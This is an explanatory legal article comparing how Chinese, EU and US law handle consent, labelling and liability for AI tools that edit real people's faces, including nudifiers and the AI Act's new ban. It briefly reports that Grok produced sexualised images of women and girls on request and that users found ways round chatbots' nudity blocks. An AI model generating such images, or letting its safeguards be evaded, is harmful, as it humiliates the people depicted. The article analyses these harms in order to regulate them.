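# Consent and labelling rules for AI tools that edit real people's faces: China, Europe and the United States

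## What do face-editing tools do, and where can a law intervene?

A face-editing tool is a consumer app, website or chatbot that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to generate or alter pictures or video of an identifiable person. Many people use these tools on their own faces, to see themselves in a film scene or a new coat. Others use them to make deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered media that show a real person and could pass for authentic. Most of the legal difficulty arises because the depicted person, whose face appears in the result, is often not the person using the tool. China, the European Union and the United States all regulate these tools, but they differ in when they require consent, which labels they require and on whom they place duties.

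The technology drew wide attention in December 2017, when users of the forum site Reddit made nude pictures of famous women with a face-swapping program. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces what followed. The early programs required technical skill and gave uneven results. Apps then automated the skilled work and large image models replaced smaller ones, so a user now needs one photo and a few minutes. In December 2025, users of the social network X generated thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the site.

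### The kinds of tool

Consumers can use five main kinds of face-editing tool. A face-swap tool puts a face from one picture onto a body in another picture or a video. An instruction-based photo editor takes an uploaded picture and a written request, such as "put him in a spacesuit", and redraws whatever has to change. A video generator animates the person in a single still photo. A nudifier is built or marketed to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual image. General chatbots with image functions, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, can do much of this.

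*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular nudifier websites in July 2024. Eighteen advertised a model that predicts what the body under the clothing might look like and paints that guess into the photo. Another swapped the person's face onto a naked body, and the last employed human "experts" who ran AI tools for the customer. Nine of the 20 also offered to place the person in a sexual act.

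These kinds of tool overlap. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists face swappers, video generators, image editors and clothes changers made for the fashion trade as tools that can produce sexual images when their makers leave out safeguards. Articles recommending the "best undressing apps" named ordinary photo editors alongside dedicated nudifiers. A law that targets tools by their purpose will therefore miss general chatbots, while one that targets them by capability will reach nearly every image model on the market. The EU's ban on nudifiers, in force since 2 December 2026, takes the broader approach but exempts tools with adequate safeguards.

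### One photo, three edits

Suppose a user copies a colleague's portrait from their employer's website and uploads it to a face-editing tool three times. The user makes (a) a joke film scene with the colleague as the hero, (b) a fake advertisement in which the colleague recommends a product, and (c) a nude image of the colleague.

The journalist Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that a user of a typical nudifier needs only an email address to open an account and an ordinary portrait to upload, and that the first few pictures are free. Further pictures cost between 10 and 50 US cents each in the price lists that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected. The user then chooses a template or writes an instruction, and the provider, the company that develops the tool or offers it to the public under its own name, runs the model and returns a picture.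 Once the user saves the file, the provider can no longer control it, and any mark inside the file may be the only remaining link to the tool. Finally, the user posts the picture on a social network or in a group chat.

Some pictures are generated and published in one step, on one company's platform. Grok answered requests directly in the comment threads of X, often beneath a photo that the woman herself had posted. In *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?*, Xin and Wang (2026) regard this merging of tool and platform as one reason harmful pictures now spread so fast.

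At the other extreme, a user can download an open model and run it at home, where no company sees the photos. A technique called low-rank adaptation lets the user train the model to reproduce a particular person's face from a handful of photos. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 models adapted to real people's likenesses and offered for public download since late 2022, according to a review by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

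### Deceived viewers and wronged people

Laws on face editing address two different harms. Viewers may believe something false, and a person's face may be used without their consent.

The false advertisement deceives customers, who think that the colleague vouches for the product, and wrongs the colleague, who never did. The film scene probably deceives nobody, though the colleague may still resent it. The nude wrongs the colleague even if every viewer knows that it is fake. Decent evidence supports this last point. The face swaps of the 2010s looked less real than today's pictures, but Ding and colleagues still describe them as extremely harmful to the women in them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue analysed requests for such pictures and the discussions around them, and found that a common motive was to humiliate the woman in public. On X, users typed their requests to Grok in open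 threads, where any reader could see that a machine had made the result.

A label tells viewers that AI made or altered a picture, so it can address deception but not a lack of consent, such as when someone makes a fake nude of a colleague. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the labelling duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, are meant to reduce risks such as impersonation, deception and fraud. The Act's Recital 137 adds that meeting those duties does not make the use of a system or its output lawful.

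The two harms overlap. Some of the damage to the colleague comes from other people's false beliefs, for instance if a manager thinks the nude is a real photo, and a label can reduce that part. Consent does not by itself prevent deception. If the colleague agrees to appear in the advertisement but has never used the product, nobody has misused the colleague's face, but the advertisement still deceives customers.

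### Five points where a law can act

Between the upload and the aftermath there are five points at which a law can step in.

| Point | What a law can require | Who can bear the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before upload | Consent of the depicted person | User, provider |
| During generation | Refusal to make certain pictures | Provider; app store, which can refuse the tool |
| On the output | A visible label, a machine-readable mark | Provider, professional user |
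| During spread | Removal, labels, preservation of marks | Platform |
| Afterwards | Deletion, compensation, punishment | User; sometimes provider or platform |

Xin and Wang instead use three stages (prevention, control during spread, and remedies), and Ding and colleagues map 11 categories of technology, from training data to payment processors. The five points used here are enough to compare the laws of three jurisdictions.

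**Consent before upload.** A user who accepts a tool's terms of service consents only for themselves, not for a colleague whose photo they upload. Many providers therefore add a checkbox where the user states that the depicted person has agreed, but they don't verify this. Verified consent means that the provider confirms the agreement with the depicted person, for example by asking them for a live face scan and comparing it with the uploaded photo.

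A checkbox stops users who had not thought about consent but not those willing to lie, and many nudifiers don't have one. Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied, ten required the depicted person's consent in their terms of service, and only seven mentioned it anywhere a user would see it before making a picture. Age checks are similarly weak. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 163 nudifier sites accessible to British users in April 2026; 61 asked visitors to click "yes" to confirm they were adults, and two verified it. Requiring verified consent would block all three edits of the colleague's photo, including the harmless joke. It would also let politicians veto satire unless the law made an exception.

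A provider can limit what its tool generates by refusing instructions, filtering the finished picture or removing sexual material from the training data. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, although users have found ways round the blocks. Such limits work best against nude images, because software can recognise nudity. No filter can tell from the pixels whether the person shown agreed to advertise a product. Operators of nudifiers do not want to filter out the images they sell, so a law aimed at them has to ban the tool or cut it off from its customers.

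App stores can cut off some access to nudifying tools. Apple and Google both prohibit apps that make non-consensual nudes, yet the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found such apps in both stores in March 2026. By June the same searches no longer turned them up, so the stores can evidently remove these apps when they choose to. But nudifier websites don't depend on app stores, and the 181 sites in the Institute's survey drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month.

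**Marks on the output.** The AI Act requires the provider to put a machine-readable mark in the file and the deployer to add a visible label to a deepfake. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A user who posts the joke film scene on a private social media account therefore does not have to label it, and the European Commission gives almost exactly this case as an example. The provider must still mark the file. A company that publishes the false advertisement to sell its product is a deployer and must label it.

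When an edited picture spreads online, a law can intervene by placing duties on platforms. A platform that only hosts the picture is neither a provider nor a deployer under the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can only encourage it to keep the marks intact. Other laws do bind platforms, such as a US federal statute that requires them to remove intimate images that people report.

Platforms also spread the tools themselves, but a duty on social networks would reach only some of the traffic. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 161 million visits to the ten busiest nudifier sites between December 2025 and February 2026. It traced 3.6% to social media and 25% to unpaid search results. More than half were direct visits, in which the user typed the address or had saved it. Some of those users may have first found the address on social media, so the 3.6% probably understates its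 role.

After an edited image is published, the colleague can demand deletion, sue for compensation or go to the police. By then, altered copies may be on other platforms, where the first platform's removal team can't delete them. It can also be unclear whom to pursue. Ding and colleagues point out that several US states have made it a crime to create AI-generated intimate images but don't specify who counts as the creator. Candidates include the user who typed the request and the company whose model generated the picture. Xin and Wang add that proof is difficult because investigators struggle to reproduce what a tool did when the same instruction may produce different pictures.

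### How each kind of mark works

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which embeds a signal for software to detect, from labelling, which displays a notice for people to see. Chinese rules call the notice an explicit label and the embedded signal an implicit label. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) read 49 American and European policy documents for *AI Watermarking* and found that the word "watermark" is used inconsistently, sometimes for a hidden pattern and sometimes for any method of tracing content.

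A visible label is a notice on or beside the picture. It may be a line of text, the small ghost that Snapchat puts on its AI images, or the optional icon that comes with the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Viewers can see it without special software, but anyone can crop it out.

Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as the date a camera records. The tool writes there that AI made the picture and adds a digital signature so that software can detect changes to the entry. But someone can delete the entry without changing the picture, a weakness that Google's paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) stresses.

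To add an invisible watermark, the tool changes pixel values by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the image, it can survive the loss of the metadata, and designers also try to make it withstand compression and cropping. Google adds one to every image its AI generates.

A stored fingerprint is a short code that the provider calculates from an image and keeps in a database, without changing the image. The provider later compares it with the code of a suspect picture; similar pictures give similar codes. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that the method needs a registry that somebody maintains. Fingerprinting is optional under the EU's code of practice.

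Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints work only if someone checks for them, so the European Commission does not accept a machine-readable mark as sufficient unless the provider also makes a means of detection available. But a shopper scrolling past the colleague's false advertisement will not run a detector. The hidden mark helps that shopper only if it is still intact when the advertisement reaches the platform, and the platform reads it and adds its own label.

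## When does Chinese law require the depicted person's consent?

Chinese law generally requires a person's consent before anyone makes, uses or publishes a recognisable picture of them. A company that processes the person's face data usually needs their consent as well. The regulation written for face-editing tools is less strict. It requires providers to remind users to obtain consent, but does not expressly require them to check that users did.

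Public concern about these tools developed in response to ZAO, a face-swap app that a company linked to the dating firm Momo released at the end of August 2019. Within seconds of a user uploading a selfie, the app put their face on an actor in a film clip. ZAO reached the top of China's iPhone download chart within days. Its terms of service gave the company a free, permanent and irrevocable licence over users' pictures, and made users responsible for ensuring that anyone else whose face they uploaded had agreed. People worried about how the company might use its customers' faces and how customers might use other people's. After an outcry, ZAO rewrote the terms, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned Momo's managers.

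### The portrait right

The Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, gives every natural person a right to their likeness. Article 1019 prohibits making, using or publishing a person's likeness without their consent, unless another law allows it. Article 1018 defines a likeness as an external image, in a video, drawing, sculpture or other medium, by which people can identify a specific person. Article 1019 also prohibits infringing the right by vilifying or defacing someone's likeness or, in the English text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, by "forgery by using information technology". Legislators added the forgery clause to a draft in April 2019, four months before ZAO appeared.

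Article 1019 of the Civil Code is broad in two ways. It covers uses that are not for profit, which the older statute did not, so a joke can infringe portrait rights just as an advertisement can. It also lists making a portrait separately from publishing it. Read literally, it requires consent even when a user generates a picture of a colleague and shows it to nobody.

Article 1020 of the Civil Code allows some uses of a portrait without consent. People may use an already published portrait, as far as necessary, for personal study, art appreciation, teaching or research, and the press may use portraits where news reporting makes it unavoidable. Another exception covers the public interest, but none specifically covers satire or parody. The Code does not require consent to take a particular form, so oral consent can be enough for the portrait right.

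### Face data and separate consent

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, is stricter about the form of consent. It classes biometric data as sensitive, and anyone who handles sensitive data must have a specific purpose and sufficient need. If they rely on the person's consent, it must be separate, meaning given specifically for one use and not bundled into general terms. A user who accepts a face-swap app's terms of service with a single click has therefore not given separate consent even to the processing of their own face.

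The law binds the "handler", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, and exempts individuals who handle data for personal or household affairs. The exemption may well cover a user who edits a colleague's photo for private amusement, but it does not cover the company running the tool.

The statute requires the individual concerned to consent voluntarily, explicitly and with full knowledge, and a box ticked by someone else meets none of those conditions. On this reading, a provider that runs the colleague's face through its model without the colleague's agreement is breaking the law, even if the user ticked the box. The provider could argue that an ordinary photo is not biometric data until software extracts facial features from it, or that it processes the picture only on the user's behalf. Neither argument looks strong for an app that advertises face swapping, because the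 swap depends on extracting those features and the provider designed the process.

For serious violations, the authorities can impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

### Article 14 and the duty to prompt

The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, apply these general rules to AI tools. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the provisions with two ministries. In the provisions, "deep synthesis" means using AI to generate or edit text, sound, pictures and video, and it expressly includes face swapping.

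The second paragraph of Article 14 covers services that let users edit faces, voices and other biometric information. One English version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), requires providers to "prompt users" to notify the people they are editing and "obtain their separate consent". Another, AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), has "independent consent", but the Personal Information Protection Law uses the same Chinese term for separate consent. The duty also applies to "technical supporters", such as a company that supplies the face-swapping model to somebody else's app.

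The provider must prompt the user, who must notify the depicted person and obtain their consent. Article 14 does not specify the wording of the prompt, when it must appear or what proof the provider must keep. A notice above the upload button or a consent checkbox appears to satisfy the provider's duty.

The rest of the regulation supports this reading. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a mobile phone or identity card number, and to deny publishing functions to unverified users. The drafters could have written a similar duty to verify the depicted person's consent, but they did not. The identity check still helps the depicted person somewhat, because it leaves a record of who made the picture.

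Providers' review duties are a weak basis for a general duty to obtain verified consent. Article 10 requires providers to review what users upload and what the tool produces, by technical or manual means. Article 7 requires them to have systems for protecting personal information, and Article 15 requires a security assessment of any tool that generates or edits faces. A regulator could argue that a provider with these duties cannot ignore hundreds of accounts uploading pictures of the same actress. The review duties can justify refusing obviously illegal pictures, but no review of a picture can show whether the person in it agreed.

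So a provider can comply with Article 14 by showing the prompt and still infringe the Personal Information Protection Law, because the prompt does not give the provider the consent it needs for its own processing. Providers that obtain verified consent do more than Article 14 requires, but the Personal Information Protection Law gives them a good reason to do so.

### Two judgments on face-swap templates

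The company in Peng v Chongqing XX Technology ran an app that let paying members swap faces in pictures and videos. It added Peng's portrait to the app for members to use, without asking Peng, and made money from doing so. Peng sued for an apology and more than 50,000 yuan. On 19 May 2023 the Chongqing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court gave final judgment for Peng on the portrait right claim. The court ordered the company to apologise and pay 3,000 yuan, roughly 430 US dollars at the time.

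According to the case summary that WIPO published for a judges' forum in 2025, a company cannot avoid liability just because its app is no longer in the app store. A court may consider whether people can still get the app elsewhere, whether somebody still updates it, and who operates it and collects the fees.

The Beijing Internet Court heard a case involving two models, Liao and Wu, who had posted short videos of themselves in traditional Chinese styles. The operator of a face-swap app had a contractor turn the videos into templates into which paying customers could insert their own faces. The contractor first replaced the models' faces with other faces, so customers saw the models' clothes, make-up and movements, but not their faces.

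A Beijing court ruled on 20 June 2024 that a face-swapping app had not infringed two models' portrait rights. According to Global Times' *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information* (2024), the judges held that a certain range of the public must be able to recognise the person in a portrait, and that neither plaintiff was still recognisable in the finished template. The court did find that the app had infringed the models' personal information rights, because the operator's contractor had collected, analysed and used their facial data without their consent to make the template. It ordered an apology and compensation for mental and economic losses. The judgment was still open to appeal when the newspaper reported it.

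The portrait right covers what viewers can see in the finished picture, while data protection law covers the processing that produces it. In a sexual face swap, the person whose face appears can rely on the portrait right. The performer whose face was replaced probably cannot, unless something else in the video identifies them, but may still have a claim over the use of their facial data. One of the Beijing judges, Sun Mingxi, also told Global Times that people in the models' position could seek protection for the labour and competitive interests behind their styling, lighting and camera work.

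Courts usually decide whether a portrait is identifiable by weighing all the circumstances together. Ruan (2026), in *论人工智能时代肖像可识别性的判断标准*, argues that this gives judges too much discretion and overlooks the different interests that the portrait right protects: dignity, identity and commercial value. A standard suited to one of these interests may be wrong for another. For example, Liao and Wu's followers might have recognised them by costume and gesture alone, which would matter much more for commercial harm than for humiliation.

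Both companies had chosen the material and put it into their own apps. Neither judgment establishes what a provider owes the depicted person when a customer uploads the photo, which is the situation Article 14 addresses.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court published guidance for judges on AI disputes, a 24-article opinion that deals more directly with uploads by users. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the opinion has considerable practical authority over how courts apply existing statutes, though it is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation and creates no new law. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (2026) suggests that the court chose this form because formal interpretations are meant to last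 and take a long time to draft, and courts already had a growing number of AI cases to decide without a comprehensive AI statute.

The main rule on faces is Article 4, published in full in the Supreme People's Court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). Courts should uphold a claim if someone used AI to process a person's name, likeness or similar attributes without consent, generated a virtual figure recognisable as that person, and used or published the figure. If the figure is shown misbehaving or making false statements in a way that lowers the person's standing, the person can also claim for damage to reputation. Similar rules protect voices, and close relatives can sue over unauthorised replicas of the dead.

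The opinion's rule on likenesses is narrower than Article 1019 of the Civil Code in one respect, because it only covers figures that someone has generated and then used or published. A user who keeps the picture on their own phone would still violate the Code's ban on making a portrait without consent. The opinion cannot amend the Code, so the depicted person could still sue under the Code, though the harder part would be proving that the private file exists.

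Bhatia (2026), in *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test*, a post on the blog of a company that sells deepfake detection, notes that the court's test is whether a person can be recognised, regardless of whether AI made the picture. Realism and labels don't affect the result either, so a correctly labelled fake can still infringe the portrait right. Small alterations may not protect the maker. Bhatia cites a report by the magazine Rest of World that the Beijing Internet Court, in March 2026, held an unauthorised face swap unlawful even though somebody had since modified the image.

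Under Article 3, liability is based on fault by default, so whoever sues must show that the defendant acted wrongly or carelessly. Judges should consider how the tool works, what its developer or provider did to prevent infringements, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. Courts may hold it against a provider if it could easily have checked consent and chose not to, although the opinion doesn't mention such checks.

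A statute can override the fault rule, and the Personal Information Protection Law does. In claims for damages under that law, the company handling the data has to prove that it was not at fault. A depicted person may therefore do better to sue over the processing of their face than over the picture.

Under Article 7, users who deliberately steer a tool into producing infringing content are liable for the harm. The provider becomes liable under the same article once it has received a notice from the depicted person and failed to act in time. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the person's real identity. The provider can act by, for example, stopping the generation of the content or blocking the instruction that produced it. The court borrowed this from the Civil Code's rule that online platforms must remove infringing material once they receive a valid notice.

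At the press conference, Si Yanli, deputy head of the court's research office, defended the borrowing by arguing that AI providers can hardly foresee what users will type and cannot review every result individually (Lv, 2026, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*). This seems to conflict with Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which has required providers to review inputs and results since 2023. The two are consistent if "review" means automatic filtering that will miss some content. The regulator can then penalise a provider for having no filter, but a court will not make it pay for every picture the filter misses.

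Providers cannot always wait for a notice. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), published in the court's newspaper, People's Court Daily, recounts that members of the court's adjudication committee refused to let companies profit without bearing responsibility. Even without a notice, judges may apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which lawyers call the red flag rule. It makes a service provider jointly liable with the user if the provider knew or should have known of an infringement and did nothing. A nudifier would be an obvious candidate, since its provider can hardly claim not to know what customers do with it. It is much less clear whether the rule applies to a general photo editor, and the opinion has no separate article on that question.

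Article 8 tells courts how to use an injunction that the Civil Code already provides for cases in which waiting for a judgment would cause damage that is hard to repair. Si gave the example of a person whose face someone had swapped into sexual material to spread a rumour. According to Liu's report on the press conference, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), the court can order the user to stop, and can order platforms and AI providers to take measures against further harm. The applicant needs evidence of both the infringement and the danger in waiting. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, stressed in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that such protection must not go beyond what is necessary, so that platforms keep some room to develop.

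### The draft on digital humans

On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China released draft measures on "digital virtual humans", the avatars that present news, sell goods in livestreams or chat with users. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) summarises the definition as virtual figures in a non-physical environment that use graphics, image processing and AI to simulate human appearance. The draft covers both fully generated avatars and those that a person controls in real time, according to a summary of *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (Ma, 2026).

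The draft divides duties among service providers, technical supporters and users, and adds safeguards for personality rights and personal data. Providers would have to monitor risks, label content and handle complaints, and penalties would rise with the severity of the violation. Ma wants lighter duties for small firms and a clearer fit with the Civil Code. The second request is reasonable, since avatars that copy real people already fall under the portrait right, the data protection law and, in most cases, Article 14. A commentary on the legal analysis site Mondaq also describes the draft as an extension of existing rules, but predicts that it will apply to brands that advertise with avatars as well as AI developers.

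The regulator has apparently not finalised the measures. The consultation closed on 6 May, and a database of pending rules lists the draft's status as "processing consultation" (Digital Policy Alert, *cybersecurity regulation in administrative measures for digital virtual human information services*, 2026). The draft is not binding until a final text appears. Even then, the measures may matter little for a single edited photo, because it is doubtful that a definition written with avatars in mind would cover one.

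### The colleague's three pictures

The user and the provider can rely only to a limited extent on the fact that the colleague's portrait was already public on the employer's website. The Personal Information Protection Law lets companies handle published data within a reasonable scope unless the person has refused, but requires consent where the handling would significantly affect the person. The Supreme People's Court applies the same standard to training AI models on published data. Training on the portrait may therefore be lawful even where generating a new picture of the colleague is not.

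For the joke film scene, the user needs the colleague's consent under Article 1019. The exception for personal study and art appreciation might cover a copy that the user keeps at home, but it is unlikely to cover one shared around the office. There is no parody exception, so the user could argue little except that the picture is harmless. The provider must at least have shown its prompt. The colleague would probably get an apology and little money, since Peng received only 3,000 yuan from a company that had used the portrait commercially.

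The fake advertisement infringes the portrait right more clearly, because the user has published a recognisable image of the colleague to sell something. It may also damage the colleague's reputation if the product is bad or the claims are false. Deceived customers have their own claim. The opinion expressly supports punitive damages where somebody uses AI to impersonate a celebrity to sell goods and this amounts to fraud. Consumer law provides for punitive damages for fraud generally, so customers should be able to claim them even though the colleague is not a celebrity.

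Chinese law prohibits pornographic material online whether or not the person shown has agreed to it, so the colleague's consent would not make the nude lawful. The provider should refuse to make the picture even if the colleague asks for it, and its duty under Article 10 to review inputs and results applies in full. If the tool produces the picture anyway, the user is liable for infringing the colleague's portrait right and very likely for damaging the colleague's reputation. The colleague can seek an injunction against the user, the platform and the provider, and Si gives a similar example. But it is up to the colleague to notify the provider or apply to the court, which requires knowing that the picture exists. Bhatia points out that the most damaging fakes tend to circulate where the person they show will never look.

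## When does European law require the depicted person's consent?

The EU has no general portrait right like the one in China's Civil Code. EU law makes consent essential for only one kind of edit, realistic intimate images. For other pictures, a provider can often rely on a different legal ground, and the depicted person has to use the portrait and criminal laws of the member states, which vary considerably.

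### The photo as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a recognisable photo of the colleague and also the finished edit, because the information does not have to be true.

A provider that runs the photo through its model needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is one, and a contract is another, but the contract must be with the person whose data the provider uses, and the colleague in the photo has not entered into one. The realistic alternative to consent is therefore "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the provider has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the depicted person's rights.

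For the joke film scene, the provider could argue that its customers have an interest in humour, that nobody can edit a photo without processing it, and that such a picture does little harm to the colleague. This argument has a reasonable chance of success, especially if the provider soon deletes the files, but it would fail for the nude.

A provider that relies on consent must be able to prove that the depicted person gave it, and a consent checkbox cannot prove that. The checkbox may still help the provider when a regulator weighs the provider's interests against the depicted person's, because it suggests that the provider took some care.

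The GDPR gives biometric data stronger protection, but it treats a facial image as biometric only when someone processes it by technical means that allow or confirm the unique identification of the person. Article 9 then restricts the use of such data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, and explicit consent is the usual exception. A face-swap model measures facial features to paint them onto another body, not to identify the person, so the provider has a good argument that Article 9 does not apply. Chinese law classes biometric data as sensitive whether or not it is used to identify someone, so the same swap can require separate consent in China and no consent in Europe.

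A provider that uses a live face check to verify consent is more likely to fall under Article 9, because the check is a form of identification. If a user uploads a stranger's photo and then scans their own face, the provider processes the stranger's biometric data before finding out that the stranger never agreed.

Article 9 also protects data about a person's sex life. In December 2025, the EU Court of Justice applied it in Russmedia, a case about a false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site. The advertisement used a woman's photos and presented her as offering sexual services. The court held that before publishing such an advertisement, the marketplace must check whether the advertiser is the person shown, and must refuse it if the advertiser is someone else who cannot show that person's explicit consent. Although the judgment concerned a marketplace rather than an image generator,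 it gives the depicted person a strong argument that a company handling sexual images of identifiable people cannot leave the question of consent to its customers.

The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", but it does apply to companies that supply the means for it. Since its Lindqvist judgment of 2003, the Court of Justice has held that publishing data on the internet for an indefinite number of people is not a household activity. A user who edits the colleague's portrait at home and shows it to a flatmate is therefore exempt, but one who posts it publicly needs a legal ground, just as the provider does.

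Data protection authorities regard these tools as within their remit. In February 2026, 61 authorities from around the world signed a joint statement on AI images of real people, covering defamatory pictures as well as intimate ones, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*. The statement creates no new duties, and under the GDPR the colleague usually still has to discover the picture, object to the processing and ask for deletion.

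### The ban on tools that make intimate images

After the outcry over Grok's pictures of women, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans aimed at AI tools themselves to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

One ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of reporting hotlines, stresses that neither the provider's duty nor the user's is a blanket ban on image generators.

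A provider violates the ban on intimate images if its system is intended to make them, as a nudifier is. The provider of a general image editor or chatbot also violates the ban if two conditions are met. First, the system's design, training or functions make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, the provider has not put in place reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse once someone observes or reports it.

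A photo-editing tool would probably meet both conditions if it undressed people whenever the user replaced "naked" with a euphemism, but probably neither if it produced a single nude after hours of trickery.

Recital 12, which explains the ban but doesn't itself impose duties, lists measures a provider could take, including refusals, filters, abuse detection and a reporting channel. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider that installs a filter in 2026 and never updates it may therefore be in breach later, when better filters exist or users have published a way around the old one.

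The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudifier with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000. An order to leave the market is probably a bigger threat to such a business, if an authority can find its operators.

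National authorities supervise most systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems embedded in very large platforms and most chatbots that run on their own developer's general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, individuals can complain to these authorities or enforce the ban directly in court.

#### What counts as consent

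Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and the depicted person must give it "for that generation or manipulation". The first four adjectives come from the GDPR's general definition of consent, and "explicit" comes from its rules on sensitive data. A person's agreement to one nude image would therefore not cover another, and posting a holiday photo on social media is not consent to having it edited. An employer who asked a junior employee for permission would struggle to show that the employee gave it freely.

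The legislators left some tools for making intimate images legal, such as one that an adult performer uses on pictures of themselves. But recital 12 requires the provider of such a tool to distribute it in a way that enables "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". This is the closest the European rules on face editing come to a duty to obtain verified consent, and it's hard to see how a consent checkbox could meet the requirement. China's Article 14 requires a provider only to prompt the user to obtain consent.

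The one exception for people who cannot consent allows doctors to use AI to produce nude depictions of a patient for diagnosis or treatment, for instance in an emergency.

#### What the ban leaves out

The ban covers only certain body parts: the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Recital 12 expressly excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. If a user humiliates the colleague by having their clothes replaced with a small bikini, the tool's provider does not violate the ban.

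The person's face, voice or body must also be realistic, but the setting need not be, so a credible nude of the colleague on the moon would count. The body need not match the colleague's real one, so a nudifier's provider cannot escape the rule by arguing that the image is only a guess. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies do not count.

Another limit applies to material that is already intimate. Brightening a nude photo, changing its background or adding a caption is not "manipulation", because the edit does not expose more of any intimate parts or change the nature of the sexual activity.

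A provider could argue, though weakly, that this limit exempts a tool that swaps the colleague's face into an existing pornographic film, the oldest kind of deepfake. Read literally, the limit seems to apply, because the swap exposes no more skin than the film already showed and leaves the sexual activity unchanged. But Recital 12 describes the excluded edits as "mere enhancement", and a new face changes whose body viewers think they are seeing. The colleague was not exposed at all before the swap and appears completely exposed after it. A court could also treat the result as newly generated material, which falls outside the exclusion because the exclusion applies only to manipulation.

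### Does the ban bind a private user?

Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish digital rights site, that anyone who uses AI on a home computer to undress another person breaks EU law. The Commission's announcement could give the same impression, since it says that nobody may use such systems in the EU.

The regulation's text, however, suggests that the ban does not cover private users. It prohibits use only where "the deployer" uses the system for the purpose of making the material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone engaged in a personal, non-professional activity. The amendment left that definition unchanged. A private user who makes a nude of a colleague out of spite, with no business purpose, therefore probably does not violate the ban.

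The older prohibitions were less clear about whom they bound. PYMNTS's *Prohibited practices under the AI Act* observed that Article 5 named neither providers nor deployers, and argued that it could bind other people too. The legislators removed most of that doubt by writing "deployer" into the new rule. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also list personal, non-professional activity among the Act's exclusions. *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, advised clients that most of the general exclusions can still apply to prohibited practices.

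An authority could still argue that producing sexual images of another person is not "purely" personal, because it intrudes on that person's life. Anyone who makes nudes for paying customers is acting professionally, even if they work from home. The AI Act's exemption depends on whether the activity is professional, while the GDPR's depends heavily on how widely the user spreads the data. A hobbyist who posts fakes to thousands of strangers could therefore have duties under the GDPR without being a deployer under the AI Act.

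The Commission published draft guidelines on both new bans on the day the bans began to apply. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) describes the draft as an addition to the 2025 guidelines, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Even the final version will not settle the question of private users. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

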